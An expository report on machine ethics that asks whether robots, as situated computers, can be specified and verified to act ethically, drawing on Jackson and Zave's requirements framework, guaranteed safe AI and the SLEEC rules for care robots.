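# Robots as computers in the world: can ethics be programmed into them?

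## What does it mean to call a robot a computer in the world?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. The related field of robot ethics also covers how people ought to design, use and treat robots. Until the end of the twentieth century, machine ethics was mostly a subject for science fiction, but since about 2000 philosophers, computer scientists and engineers have worked on it seriously. One argument in the field starts from the fact that every robot contains a computer. Software engineers have methods for specifying what a program must do and checking that it does it. If a robot is a computer with sensors and motors attached, the same methods should allow engineers to specify what acting ethically requires and build a robot that complies. How far this argument holds depends on what difference the sensors and motors make.

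### Sensing, thinking and acting

Robots range from vacuum cleaners to armed aircraft, so the usual definition is broad. In *Robots and Ethics*, the roboticist George Bekey defines a robot as "a machine that senses, thinks and acts". On this definition, a robot is a physical object, not only software. Its sensors, such as cameras, microphones and touch switches, collect information. Its own computing hardware processes that information, and its actuators (motors and other devices that turn a signal into movement or force) act on the world.

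Bekey deliberately left "thinks" vague, so that it covers anything from a yes-or-no decision to an imitation of human reasoning. This makes his definition broad. Mel Siegel of Carnegie Mellon University, in an interview with Serious Science, called it the classical definition among his colleagues and remarked that it also covers most modern household appliances.

Bekey also observes that a machine can be a robot in some of its functions and not in others. This matters more for ethics than the exact boundary between robots and other machines. The Predator, an uncrewed military aircraft, is a robot when it takes off, navigates and lands, but not as a weapon, so long as a person decides to fire and controls the missile's release. Questions about programming ethics into a machine therefore arise separately for each function, and they concern the choices that its own program determines.

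Sensing, thinking and acting form a loop. A sensor produces a reading, the program computes a command from it, and a motor carries out the command. This slightly changes the surroundings, so the next reading is different. If a wheel slips on a rug while a robot is carrying a cup across a room, the next camera image shows the doorway further to the left than it should be, and the program corrects the steering. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks describes robots that rely heavily on this loop. Sometimes a robot's first action changes something in the world, and sensing that change triggers the second action, so the program doesn't have to sequence the two itself.

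Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguished two properties of such machines. A situated system responds to its current environment rather than to an abstract description of it. An embodied system has a body, and its actions immediately affect what it senses. An airline reservation system is situated because it answers thousands of requests a second from a constantly changing database, but it is not embodied because it interacts with the world only by sending and receiving messages. The industrial paint-spraying robots of Brooks's day were embodied but not situated. They had to cope with gravity, but they went through a fixed series of movements without perceiving the shape in front of them. From here on, this report uses "situated" to cover both properties, so a situated computer takes its inputs from its surroundings through sensors, and its outputs change those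 surroundings.

In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2010) describes robots in much the same way, as "computers with obvious input-output relations to the material world". He concludes from this that robot ethics should aim to find rules and policies that keep real robots from harming people, rather than to solve ethical problems with the help of computers.

### A payroll program and a care robot

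Most software, such as a payroll program, works on inputs that its programmers defined in advance, and running it does not change what those inputs describe. At the end of the month, a payroll program receives a file with each employee's hours, hourly rate and tax code, computes what each person is due, writes out the payments and stops. Its programmers decided which fields the file contains and which values each field may take, and they can have the program reject a negative number of hours. Nothing the program does alters the hours that people worked.

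Computer scientists call a program transformational if it turns a given input into an output and then ends. Ngo (2016), in *Reactive and Synchronous Reactive Programming*, credits David Harel and Amir Pnueli with the contrasting term "reactive system", for one that communicates continuously with its environment. *Extended State Diagrams and Reactive Systems* gives the example of a traffic-light controller, whose inputs are never all ready at once because they keep coming, and may come in an unexpected order.

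A robot is reactive, and it also has difficulty interpreting its inputs. For example, a robot that helps an elderly woman who lives alone might enter the kitchen, where its camera captures an image of her lying on the floor. Its program receives pixels, distance measurements and sound, with nothing to label the event a fall. She may have broken a hip, or she may be doing her back exercises or reaching for a spoon under the cooker.

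The software consultant Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, contrasts hitting a key on a keyboard with one car hitting another. There is no uncertainty about whether someone hit a particular key, because engineers built the circuitry to settle that question, but whether two cars hit each other in a traffic incident can be uncertain. The payroll program deals only in facts like the keystroke, while the robot in the kitchen has to work from facts that can be in doubt, like the collision.

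Whatever the program computes next also affects the woman on the floor. If the robot speaks to her, she may answer, and her answer is a new input. If it drives closer, the camera gets a better view, but the robot may now stand where she needs to put her hand to get up. Sending no command to the motors also has consequences. Roger Gay, who worked on learning software for robots, imagined in *A Developer's Perspective* (2010) robots standing motionless beside a human in need. He thought that such a robot, as long as it had not caused the trouble, would differ little in this respect from a car or a washing machine. He hoped for something better, in particular care robots vigilant enough to recognise when something is wrong.

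Engineers can sometimes make the surroundings fit the robot. Around 1970, Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, found its way through bare, carefully lit rooms with plain walls and dark baseboards, containing only large painted blocks and wedges. Brooks judged that it worked only because of this preparation. Nobody can prepare an old woman's kitchen in the same way, and a robot that works there will have to come close to her. In *On autonomous robots*, Bekey (1998) expected future robots to place food in people's mouths and help them from bed to wheelchair, and he wanted these robots to be extremely safe and reliable. He wrote that this is difficult because noise corrupts measurements, parts break, and the world keeps changing in ways engineers cannot accurately predict.

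### Requirement, assumption, specification, verification

Software engineers have terms to describe the gap between a program and the world it is supposed to affect. Jackson uses the example of a lift. The people who order the lift want it to come to their floor when they press the button. That is a requirement, meaning a statement of what should be true in the world. It mentions people, floors and a moving car, and need not mention software.

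The software can only switch the elevator's motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Where the car stops also depends on how the machinery behaves. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the program cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. That the car travels those 8 inches is a domain assumption (Jackson calls it an "environment assertion"), a statement about behavior in the world that the engineers rely on but the program does not control. The instruction to cut the motor when the sensor comes on is part of the specification, a precise statement of what the machine must do given its sensor readings.

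If the brake wears and the car now travels 12 inches after the motor stops, it will halt nearly four inches too high, and people will trip over the step. The program has followed its specification, but the requirement is not met. Jackson distinguishes such disasters from those caused by a programming error, as with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

Turning a requirement into a specification often means finding something the machine can control in place of what people care about. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The software cannot make visitors put coins in the slot, and it receives no signal when someone walks in. It receives a signal for each coin and each push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, so the specification has to be written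 in terms of coins, pushes and locks. Jackson and Zave require only that entries never outnumber payments, because a rule that each payment must be followed by one entry would be a nuisance for teachers who pay for a whole class.

A reasonable requirement for the care robot is that nobody in the house is left injured without help. Any attempt to meet it might rest on domain assumptions, such as that a conscious person answers when spoken to and that the telephone works. The specification would then state what the robot must do with its wheels, loudspeaker and telephone for each pattern of readings from its camera and microphone.

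Verification is checking, by proof, exhaustive search or test, that a system meets its specification. Engineers have verified robot programs for decades. Brooks reports that Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the institute that had built Shakey, formally described how the sensors and motors of a robot named Flakey related to the world, then generated provably correct programs from that description. He adds that the validity of their sensor and motor models may limit the technique. If a sensor model is wrong, the proof still holds for the program, but the robot may not behave as the proof predicts.

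### Four kinds of ethical agent

A robot can have ethical effects without containing any ethical rules. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by how ethics enters into their working. One kind, the ethical impact agent, is a machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robot jockey used in camel races in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders. A digital watch also qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.

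An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Moor cites aircraft with devices that warn pilots of an approaching collision, and cash machines, which must pay out the right amount. A care robot whose wheels stop as soon as its bumper touches a person is also an implicit ethical agent. Its designers added the bumper circuit because they thought hurting people was wrong, but the circuit works without containing any statement of that belief.

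Explicit ethical agents are machines that represent ethical considerations and use them to choose their actions. Moor expects them to handle various situations and to resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. He imagines a robot that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and has to decide whom to help first. The care robot would be an explicit ethical agent if its program weighed the woman's safety against her privacy before it called anyone.

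Full ethical agents, too, can make ethical judgements and often justify them, but they also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human. The only robot examples are fictional, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, if we grant that Data is conscious. Moor thinks that full ethical agents are too ambitious a goal and that implicit ones are too modest. Most of what follows concerns implicit and explicit ethical agents, because engineers can try to specify, build and test both without first settling what consciousness is.

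### Ethics as instructions

The best-known attempt to write ethics as instructions for robots comes from Isaac Asimov's short stories, in which the manufacturers imprint three laws on every robot's brain:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not, "through inaction", let one come to harm.
2. It must carry out what human beings order, except where doing so would break the First Law.
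3. It must keep itself in existence, so far as the first two Laws leave it free to do so.

The Laws have an attractive structure, because their ranking settles in advance which law gives way when two conflict, but their content causes problems. Moor notes that the First Law's clause on inaction might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, and that a robot assistant might block many of its owner's plans because they involve some risk. Bekey asks whether a household robot that may never injure a human being could defend its owner against a violent intruder. Because no sensor measures "harm", the First Law is, in engineering terms, a requirement but not yet a specification.

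Asimov's Laws also don't explain why these instructions, and not others, should count as ethical. Moral philosophers usually sort their answers into three families. Duty-based ethics holds that an act is right when it respects duties and rights, such as the duty to keep a promise, even if breaking them would have better results. Consequence-based ethics holds that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone it affects. Virtue ethics holds that the right act is what an honest, kind and brave person would do. All three imply that the care robot should fetch help for a woman who is calling for it, but they may well imply different actions if she is on the kitchen floor and says that she is fine and wants nobody told.

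## Why should methods for correct software also work for ethics?

The three families of ethical theory may disagree about the woman on the kitchen floor who wants nobody told. An engineer could reply that this need not stop anyone from programming a robot. Whoever builds it can choose one answer, write it down precisely and check that the robot complies, as engineers do with everything else they want a machine to do. In steps, the argument is:

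1. A robot's program and the inputs that reach it determine what the robot does.
2. Software engineers have methods for stating which behaviour of a program is correct, and for checking that the program behaves that way.
3. Acting ethically is a way of behaving.
4. Therefore engineers can state what acting ethically is for a robot, and check that the robot does it.

The claim about programs and inputs holds up well even for a robot that runs on a neural network, because a network is a program. If it draws random numbers, they count as inputs. As with the lift, though, the program determines only the commands sent to the motors, not everything that then happens to the woman.

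Some philosophers would say that acting ethically takes more than behaving in a certain way. On their view, a kind act needs a kind motive, and a robot has no motives. This objection matters less for Moor's implicit and explicit ethical agents, because the engineers who build them are concerned with what the machines do.

The argument is weakest where it moves from software in general to ethics. Engineers can state correct behaviour for payroll programs and lifts, but that doesn't mean they can state it for every kind of behaviour. Nobody has written a specification for telling a funny joke, for example. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people can state ethical behaviour precisely and in terms a robot can act on.

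### A developer's version of the argument

Roger Gay made a practical case for this in *A Developer's Perspective*, his interview in Gerhard Dabringer's collection *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). His company's robot software, Brainstorm, used genetic programming, in which a computer generates a population of programs, runs them and measures how well each one does. It keeps the best, combines parts of two "parent" programs into a new one, makes a few random changes and repeats the process. Brainstorm could do this in a built-in simulation, so the robot didn't have to physically test every program.

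Engineers write the fitness function, the program that scores the results, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Gay called fitness functions "our way of specifying good and bad". People still have to write the specification, though it is now a score instead of a list of instructions.

Gay was also optimistic about the laws of war. He thought that putting the Geneva Conventions into machine-readable form would not be complex. The harder technical problem, he thought, was getting a robot to recognise circumstances well enough to apply the rules. It would have to tell a green uniform from green civilian clothing, and a soldier ready to fight from one surrendering. He proposed building and testing robots, comparing their performance with that of people, and recording the roles and circumstances in which they did well enough. Armies would then use autonomous machines only in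 those roles and circumstances. He imagined an open project to encode the Conventions, which could grow into international standards and benchmarks. He expected the first machines to fail some of the tests.

His experimental evidence was slight. At the end of a larger project, his colleagues had a humanoid robot in Barcelona learn to recognise a can of Coca-Cola, and learn that a thirsty person is happy to receive one. From this it formed its own rules for pleasing people. The team had also planned to give it an ethical choice between fetching the drink and recharging its battery, but they ran out of time. The robot learned how to please someone after its developers had decided that pleasing people was good.

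Gay added that genetic programming can in principle produce any program a computer can run, and concluded that there is no practical limit to what it can accomplish. However, the search still needs a fitness function that ranks ethical programs highest, and being able to reach every program does not provide one.

Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose a more formal version in *Formal Raising*. They would write selected moral values as properties that a machine can check, and use these properties both while developing an AI system and when the system chooses actions. They accept that societies and institutions rank values differently. On their account, a proof can show that a system follows one declared ethical model, but not that the model is right. This is a sensible reply to the disagreement among ethical theories, although somebody still has to choose the model.

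### What a specification looks like

One common form of specification is a pair of conditions on a single routine. Suppose that the care robot has a routine for handing over a cup:

- Precondition: the gripper holds the cup, and someone is pulling on it with a force of at least 2 newtons.
- Postcondition: the gripper is open, and the arm is where it was.

If the precondition is true when the routine starts, the postcondition must be true when it ends. If another part of the program starts the routine while nobody is pulling, the precondition is false, so the routine may drop the cup on the floor and still meet its specification.

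An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment. Drechsler and Plump give this example, in a notation modelled on the Property Specification Language (PSL), a standard language for checking hardware designs:

`always (dangerous_action -> authorized)`

The machine must have authorisation whenever it takes a dangerous action. Another part of the model must ensure that `authorized` becomes true only after a person has given valid permission.

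Many duties concern what must happen next, and for these engineers use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Drechsler and Plump's example of a timed rule is:

`always (life_threat_detected -> next_a[1..2](assistance))`

They explain it as requiring assistance within two steps of detecting a threat to life. In standard PSL, `next_a` requires assistance at every step in that window, whereas `next_e` requires it at one step or more, so an engineer who confuses the two will verify the wrong duty. Engineers can check such a rule with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of states possible in a model of the robot. It either confirms the rule or produces a sequence that breaks it.

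Rules can also conflict, as they do in rule sets written for care robots. Drechsler and Plump handle conflicts with priorities. In their demonstration program, protection of life has priority 100, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. To compare two actions, the program counts the properties that each would violate at the highest priority and ranks the action with fewer violations higher. It moves down a level only if the counts are equal. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. The true answer violates protection of life and a lie violates truthfulness, so the program ranks the lie higher, although nobody wrote a rule that permits lying to save a life. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its ethical model does not decide between them.

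This is clear and easy to inspect, but rigid. The robot's decision depends entirely on whether staying on the floor counts as a danger to the woman's life, a true-or-false value that the program receives from elsewhere. The robot follows her wish if the value is false but overrides it every time if the value is true, because no violation of autonomy can outweigh one violation at priority 100.

### Where the method has worked

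Robot engineers have successfully used methods for correct software for decades to prevent collisions, falls and excessive force. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of a robot and its environment. In a simple case, a state is a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and forces, and the unsafe subset contains the combinations that must never occur.

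Take a robot that drives towards a person who is standing still. Two numbers are enough, the distance *d* between them and the robot's speed *v*. Let the unsafe states be those in which *d* is less than 0.3 metres. The robot needs room to brake, and if it slows down at a rate *a*, it travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. So its program has to maintain

*d* ≥ 0.3 + *v*²/2*a*

At 1 metre per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop and must start to brake when it is 0.55 metres away. If we ignore sensing delays, a controller that replaces any command that would break this inequality with a command to brake will keep the robot out of the unsafe states, whatever the rest of the program does. Control barrier functions extend the same idea to more complicated machines.

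According to Sinha and colleagues, such methods give strong assurances of physical safety, and engineers have used them on autonomous vehicles, drones, four-legged robots and space robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes writing safety specifications as routine in the design of automatic controllers.

Engineers can write down the unsafe set in these cases because sensors measure distance and force, and mechanics predicts fairly well how both will change over the next second. People also rarely dispute whether two bodies have touched. These advantages don't help much with semantic safety, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, which depends on what the objects are and who the person is.

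Even physical safety becomes harder once the robot is supposed to help. A robot that lifts the woman from the floor has to touch her, so its engineers cannot treat all contact as unsafe. They have to decide how much force is too much, which depends on how brittle her bones are. Still, collision avoidance supports the argument, because it shows that engineers can specify and verify at least some of what Moor calls implicit ethical agents.

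### Three ways the proof can fail

The braking rule also shows that a proof relies on assumptions about the world. If the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, a robot that starts to brake at 0.55 metres will travel half a metre and stop 5 centimetres from the person. The robot is then in an unsafe state even though the program has met its specification.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson captured this dependence in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Engineers usually write their relation as

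K, S ⊢ R

Here K stands for the domain assumptions (K for "knowledge"), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left, so the assumptions and the specification together must guarantee the requirement. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) presents this as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when the work on requirements is finished. K and S must also be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction.

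For the lift, K includes how far the car travels after the motor stops, S specifies when the program cuts the motor, and R is the requirement that the car stop level with the floor. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* puts K in the indicative mood, which is for facts, and R in the optative, which is for wishes. This matters for ethics because a proof of K, S ⊢ R doesn't show that anyone ought to want R.

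Ethics can cause trouble at each of the three letters, starting with R, the requirement. The lift's requirement is about inches, but an ethical requirement is likely to contain words such as "harm", "consent" or "dignity". *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) notes that Zave and Jackson warned against vague and abstract terms because people may interpret them differently. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has come to harm. An hour on the kitchen floor, at the woman's own wish, may well be such a case.

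K may be false or incomplete. The assumption that a conscious person answers when spoken to is false if the woman is deaf or has lost her speech in a stroke. The robot's presence may also change the facts that K describes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles safely. This record supports an estimate of its failure rate only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. Once those drivers are used to autonomous vehicles, they may drive more aggressively around them. Similarly, the woman might learn that "I'm fine" makes the robot go away, and start saying it even when she is hurt.

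S may refer to things the robot cannot sense. For example, "Do not shoot anyone who is surrendering" cannot serve as a specification, because no sensor can detect surrender. Drechsler and Plump's reasoning program has the same problem. It receives each action with values such as `endanger_human_life` already set to true or false, and they acknowledge that it cannot check whether these values match the real situation.

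Engineers can repair S with a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the robot cannot sense. Raised hands might stand in for surrender, or a spoken "yes" for consent. The robot can then carry out S, but the difficulty moves to K, which must now include the assumption that people who say "yes" do consent. The repair may also make the difficulty worse. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises for that proxy.

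### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this kind of assurance to advanced AI systems. Their family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

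In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model corresponds to K. The safety specification, despite its name, is closer to R, because it concerns effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues chose this approach deliberately because they want to verify outcomes. Without a world model, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs.

One of their examples is a household robot for people who need support at home. Its specification includes cleaning rooms, bringing things to people and moving safely around them, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The world model covers the variety of homes and the constraints on the robot's behaviour. This outlines a problem but, like Asimov's First Law, does not define "harm".

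Andrew Dickson raised the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that any proof is about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world, not the world itself. His example was the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but no proof that the craft would land safely.

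A reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, with a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier would have to check the safety specification against every behaviour in the set. A monitor could also compare events with the model's predictions while the system runs, and switch to a more cautious mode when they diverge. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit.

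The reply is convincing for braking distances, where engineers can assume the worst floor. Even there, small errors add up. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a robot takes one step a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 92 per cent after a day and less than 8 per cent after thirty days. The real probability may be much higher, but the proof does not guarantee that. One remedy is to verify the system for a short period and then verify it again.

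With people, caution causes a different problem. If the model allows the woman to move in any way she physically can, a robot that must never touch her has to stay out of her reach, so it can't hand her a cup. The more behaviour K allows for, the less the robot can do if engineers are still to prove R. One commenter on the reply asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and another called it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible.

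The reply recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but concedes that it is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do. Most of a care robot's ethical problems depend on this. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be true of such a system, but a care robot can leave the woman injured on the floor without having an accurate model of her.

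Better automated theorem proving would not remove these problems. Dickson agreed that AI is likely to help with proofs, but he thought that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling the world and stating what people want. Later work supports his view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for robots that adapt their own behaviour, reports that formal methods are gaining ground for safety-critical requirements, but describes defining and enforcing ethical requirements as an emerging research area with open questions.

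Drechsler and Plump (2026) consider it unrealistic to verify the internal workings of arbitrary large language models with current techniques. They suggest verifying the parts around the model instead, such as its interfaces and the safety-critical decisions that engineers can separate from it. In a care robot, verification might cover the rule that stops the arm when the force is too high, but it would not cover the model's judgement that a woman on the floor is only exercising.

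## How are ethical rules written as software requirements and checked?

Drechsler and Plump's program starts from rules already written in logic. The people who know best what rules a care robot should follow are probably nurses, lawyers, ethicists and patients, but few of them write temporal logic. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for working with such people to turn broad principles into rules that a machine can follow. They called these SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Several research groups have since built a small formal language and checking tools for these rules.

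*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into five stages. The development team lists what the robot can sense and do, gathers rules from the people concerned, checks the rules for faults, builds them into the robot, and verifies that the robot obeys them. If the team finds a fault, it may have to return to an earlier stage. If it cannot remove the fault, it should not deploy the robot. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good result, because it prevents the use of a robot that would violate people's norms.

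Their example is ALMI, a prototype care robot with an arm and a mobile base. It helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if there is a fire or it detects the person lying on the floor. The developers chose these tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

### From a principle to a rule

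The first stage produces a list of capabilities, which are either events or measures. Events happen at an instant, such as `HumanOnFloor` when the robot spots someone on the floor, or `CallEmergencySupport` when it calls emergency support. Measures are values the robot can look up when needed, such as `userOccupied`, which is true if the user is busy with something personal that the robot should not interrupt.

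Ethics already affects this list. A camera that can recognise a fall raises privacy concerns for everyone in the room. A robot that can tell when a patient is unwell should also have a way to get help, so a duty of care may require engineers to add a communication channel.

In the second stage, stakeholders start from principles such as human autonomy. No sensor measures autonomy, so they choose assent as a proxy, which means the robot should ask before it calls anyone. They then map the proxy to a capability. ALMI has speech recognition, so its developers add a measure, `humanAssents`, which is true if the user has agreed to the call. A program can read this value, but each step loses some of the principle's meaning, since a person may say "yes" out of confusion or politeness.

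The rules themselves have a fixed form:

`when trigger and guard then response within time`
`unless defeater then other response`

The trigger is an event. The guard, which is optional, is a condition on measures. A defeater states when the rule does not apply and what, if anything, replaces it. Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for ALMI:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
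| R1 | `MealTime` | `InformUser` within 10 minutes | `userOccupied`: then `RemindLater` |
| R2 | `SmokeDetectorAlarm` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | `HumanOnFloor` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes | not `humanAssents`: then no `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes |

Under R3, if the woman on the kitchen floor says she is fine and wants nobody told, the robot must not call anyone for four minutes.

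### A fall and a smoke alarm

A robot cannot always obey both R2 and R3, although each rule looks sensible. Suppose the robot finds the woman on the floor at minute 0, she does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm goes off *t* minutes later. R3 bars every call from minute 0 to minute 4, while R2 requires a call between minute *t* and minute *t* + 2.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define these intervals to include their end points. The robot can therefore obey both rules only if the interval for the call extends past minute 4, which means *t* must be greater than 2. If the alarm sounds from minute 0 through minute 2, the robot will break a rule whatever it does. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by calling just after minute 4, but it has to let the fire burn for more than a minute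 first.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the bar in R3 from four minutes to one. (Their prose gives the original bar as three minutes, but the rule has four.) With the shorter bar, the robot can still make the call from just after minute 1 until minute 2 if the alarm occurs at minute 0, and it has longer if the alarm occurs later.

A conflict can also arise when the alarm sounds before the woman falls. The robot has two minutes from the alarm to call. If she falls before it has called, Feng and colleagues count this as a conflict when all the remaining time for the call lies inside the new bar. For example, if the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall, the robot must call within 30 seconds after the fall, but even the shortened bar lasts until one minute after it. The repair therefore fails if the alarm sounded between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not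 called yet.

| Alarm, in minutes after the fall | Call due by minute | When the robot may call, four-minute bar | When the robot may call, one-minute bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, not yet answered | 0.5 | never | never |
| −0.5, not yet answered | 1.5 | never | after 1 |
| 0 | 2 | never | after 1 |
| 2 | 4 | never | from 2 |
| 3 | 5 | after 4 | from 3 |

A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids the problem in the top row, but R2 does not require it to call that quickly.

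The repair also has an ethical drawback. It resolves the contradiction by cutting the protection of the woman's wish from four minutes to one, even when there is no fire. Another option is to keep the four minutes and add an exception for fire. Calinescu and colleagues do something like this later, when they describe how to build the rules into the robot. The program that blocks the call does not block it if a smoke alarm sounds at the same time. This seems the better repair, but their revised rule omits the exception, so a team that adopted it would have to add it to R3 and check the rules again.

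### Faults in a rule set

The third stage is checking the rules. Feng and colleagues define the possible faults in terms of traces, which are timed records of events and measures. A set of rules allows every trace that breaks none of the rules.

Rules conflict when the robot cannot obey all of them. In the most obvious cases, triggering a rule always leads to a violation. For example, one rule may require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request while another forbids it to open them within 40. R2 and R3 have a situational conflict, meaning they conflict only after certain sequences of events.

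A rule is redundant if removing it would not allow any new traces. Suppose that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, must signal immediately that it will open them, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule is then redundant. Raising the 20-minute limit to 40 would make the 30-minute rule necessary again.

Rules are insufficient when they allow something people want to prevent. For example, a rule that the robot must open the curtains on request does not protect the user's privacy if it makes no exception for when she is undressed. Rules are over-restrictive when they exclude something the robot is there to do. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never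 stay with her for half an hour.

R3 is over-restrictive in a more serious way. An unconscious woman cannot assent, so `humanAssents` is false and the robot must wait four minutes before it may call. Even then, no rule requires it to call. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by adding a measure, `userResponsive`, so that R3 bars the robot from calling only if the woman is responsive and does not assent. The robot now needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response, so the team must go back to the list they made in the first stage.

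Two kinds of software look for these faults. One translates each rule into a timed process, a formal description of which events may happen and when. A model checker called FDR then searches for pairs of rules that conflict or make each other redundant.

The other kind, used by Feng and colleagues, translates the whole rule set into first-order logic and gives it to a satisfiability checker, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. To test whether a rule is redundant, it searches for a trace that breaks this rule and obeys all the others. If there is none, the rule is redundant. To test for over-restrictiveness, it searches for a trace that obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose, and reports a fault if it cannot find one. To test for insufficiency, it searches for a trace in which a robot obeys every rule and still does what people wanted to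 prevent, and reports a fault if it finds one.

To find situational conflicts, the checker searches for a history after which a required action is forbidden for the whole period in which it must be done. This check misses some indirect conflicts, which Feng and colleagues call transitive, so a rule set can pass and still contain a conflict.

### What the checkers found

Feng and colleagues tested their approach on nine systems, including ALMI, a robot that dresses people, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that monitors whether drivers are attentive. Eight stakeholders, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, but in less than a minute per system the checker found:

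- 20 situational conflicts
- 8 redundant rules
- 2 cases of over-restrictiveness
- 38 undesirable behaviours that the rules did not prevent

These add up to 68 faults, although the total in the paper's abstract is 62. The stakeholders dismissed six other warnings as spurious, but only after some discussion. They discussed, for example, whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health, a question no checker can settle.

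The conflicts are the strongest evidence that the tools are useful. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three measures out of 20 or more, so a person reading the list would easily miss it. More than half of the faults were insufficiencies, which show how much careful people leave out. About 60 per cent of all the repairs added a rule. However, the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the checker's developers.

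A fault report helps only if the people who wrote the rules can understand it. FDR reports a conflict as a string of events, measures and "tocks", each tock marking one unit of time. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) had a large language model explain these strings in ordinary language and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each received rule sets with four deliberate faults and had 25 minutes to remove them. Both groups fixed all four faults with the language model, one in twelve and a half minutes and the other in the full 25, but only two of the four without it. This evidence is promising but limited, because there were only two groups, and each used the language model first and worked on a different system without it.

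*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) improved the explanations without a language model, mainly by leaving out measures unrelated to the fault. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor all resolved conflicts and insufficiencies faster with the new version. The psychologist's time for a conflict fell by more than half, and the doctor's by less than a quarter. Here too, each person used the two versions on different systems. The new reports also list rules that may be relevant to an insufficiency, but long lists helped less because people had to reread nearly all the rules.

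### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

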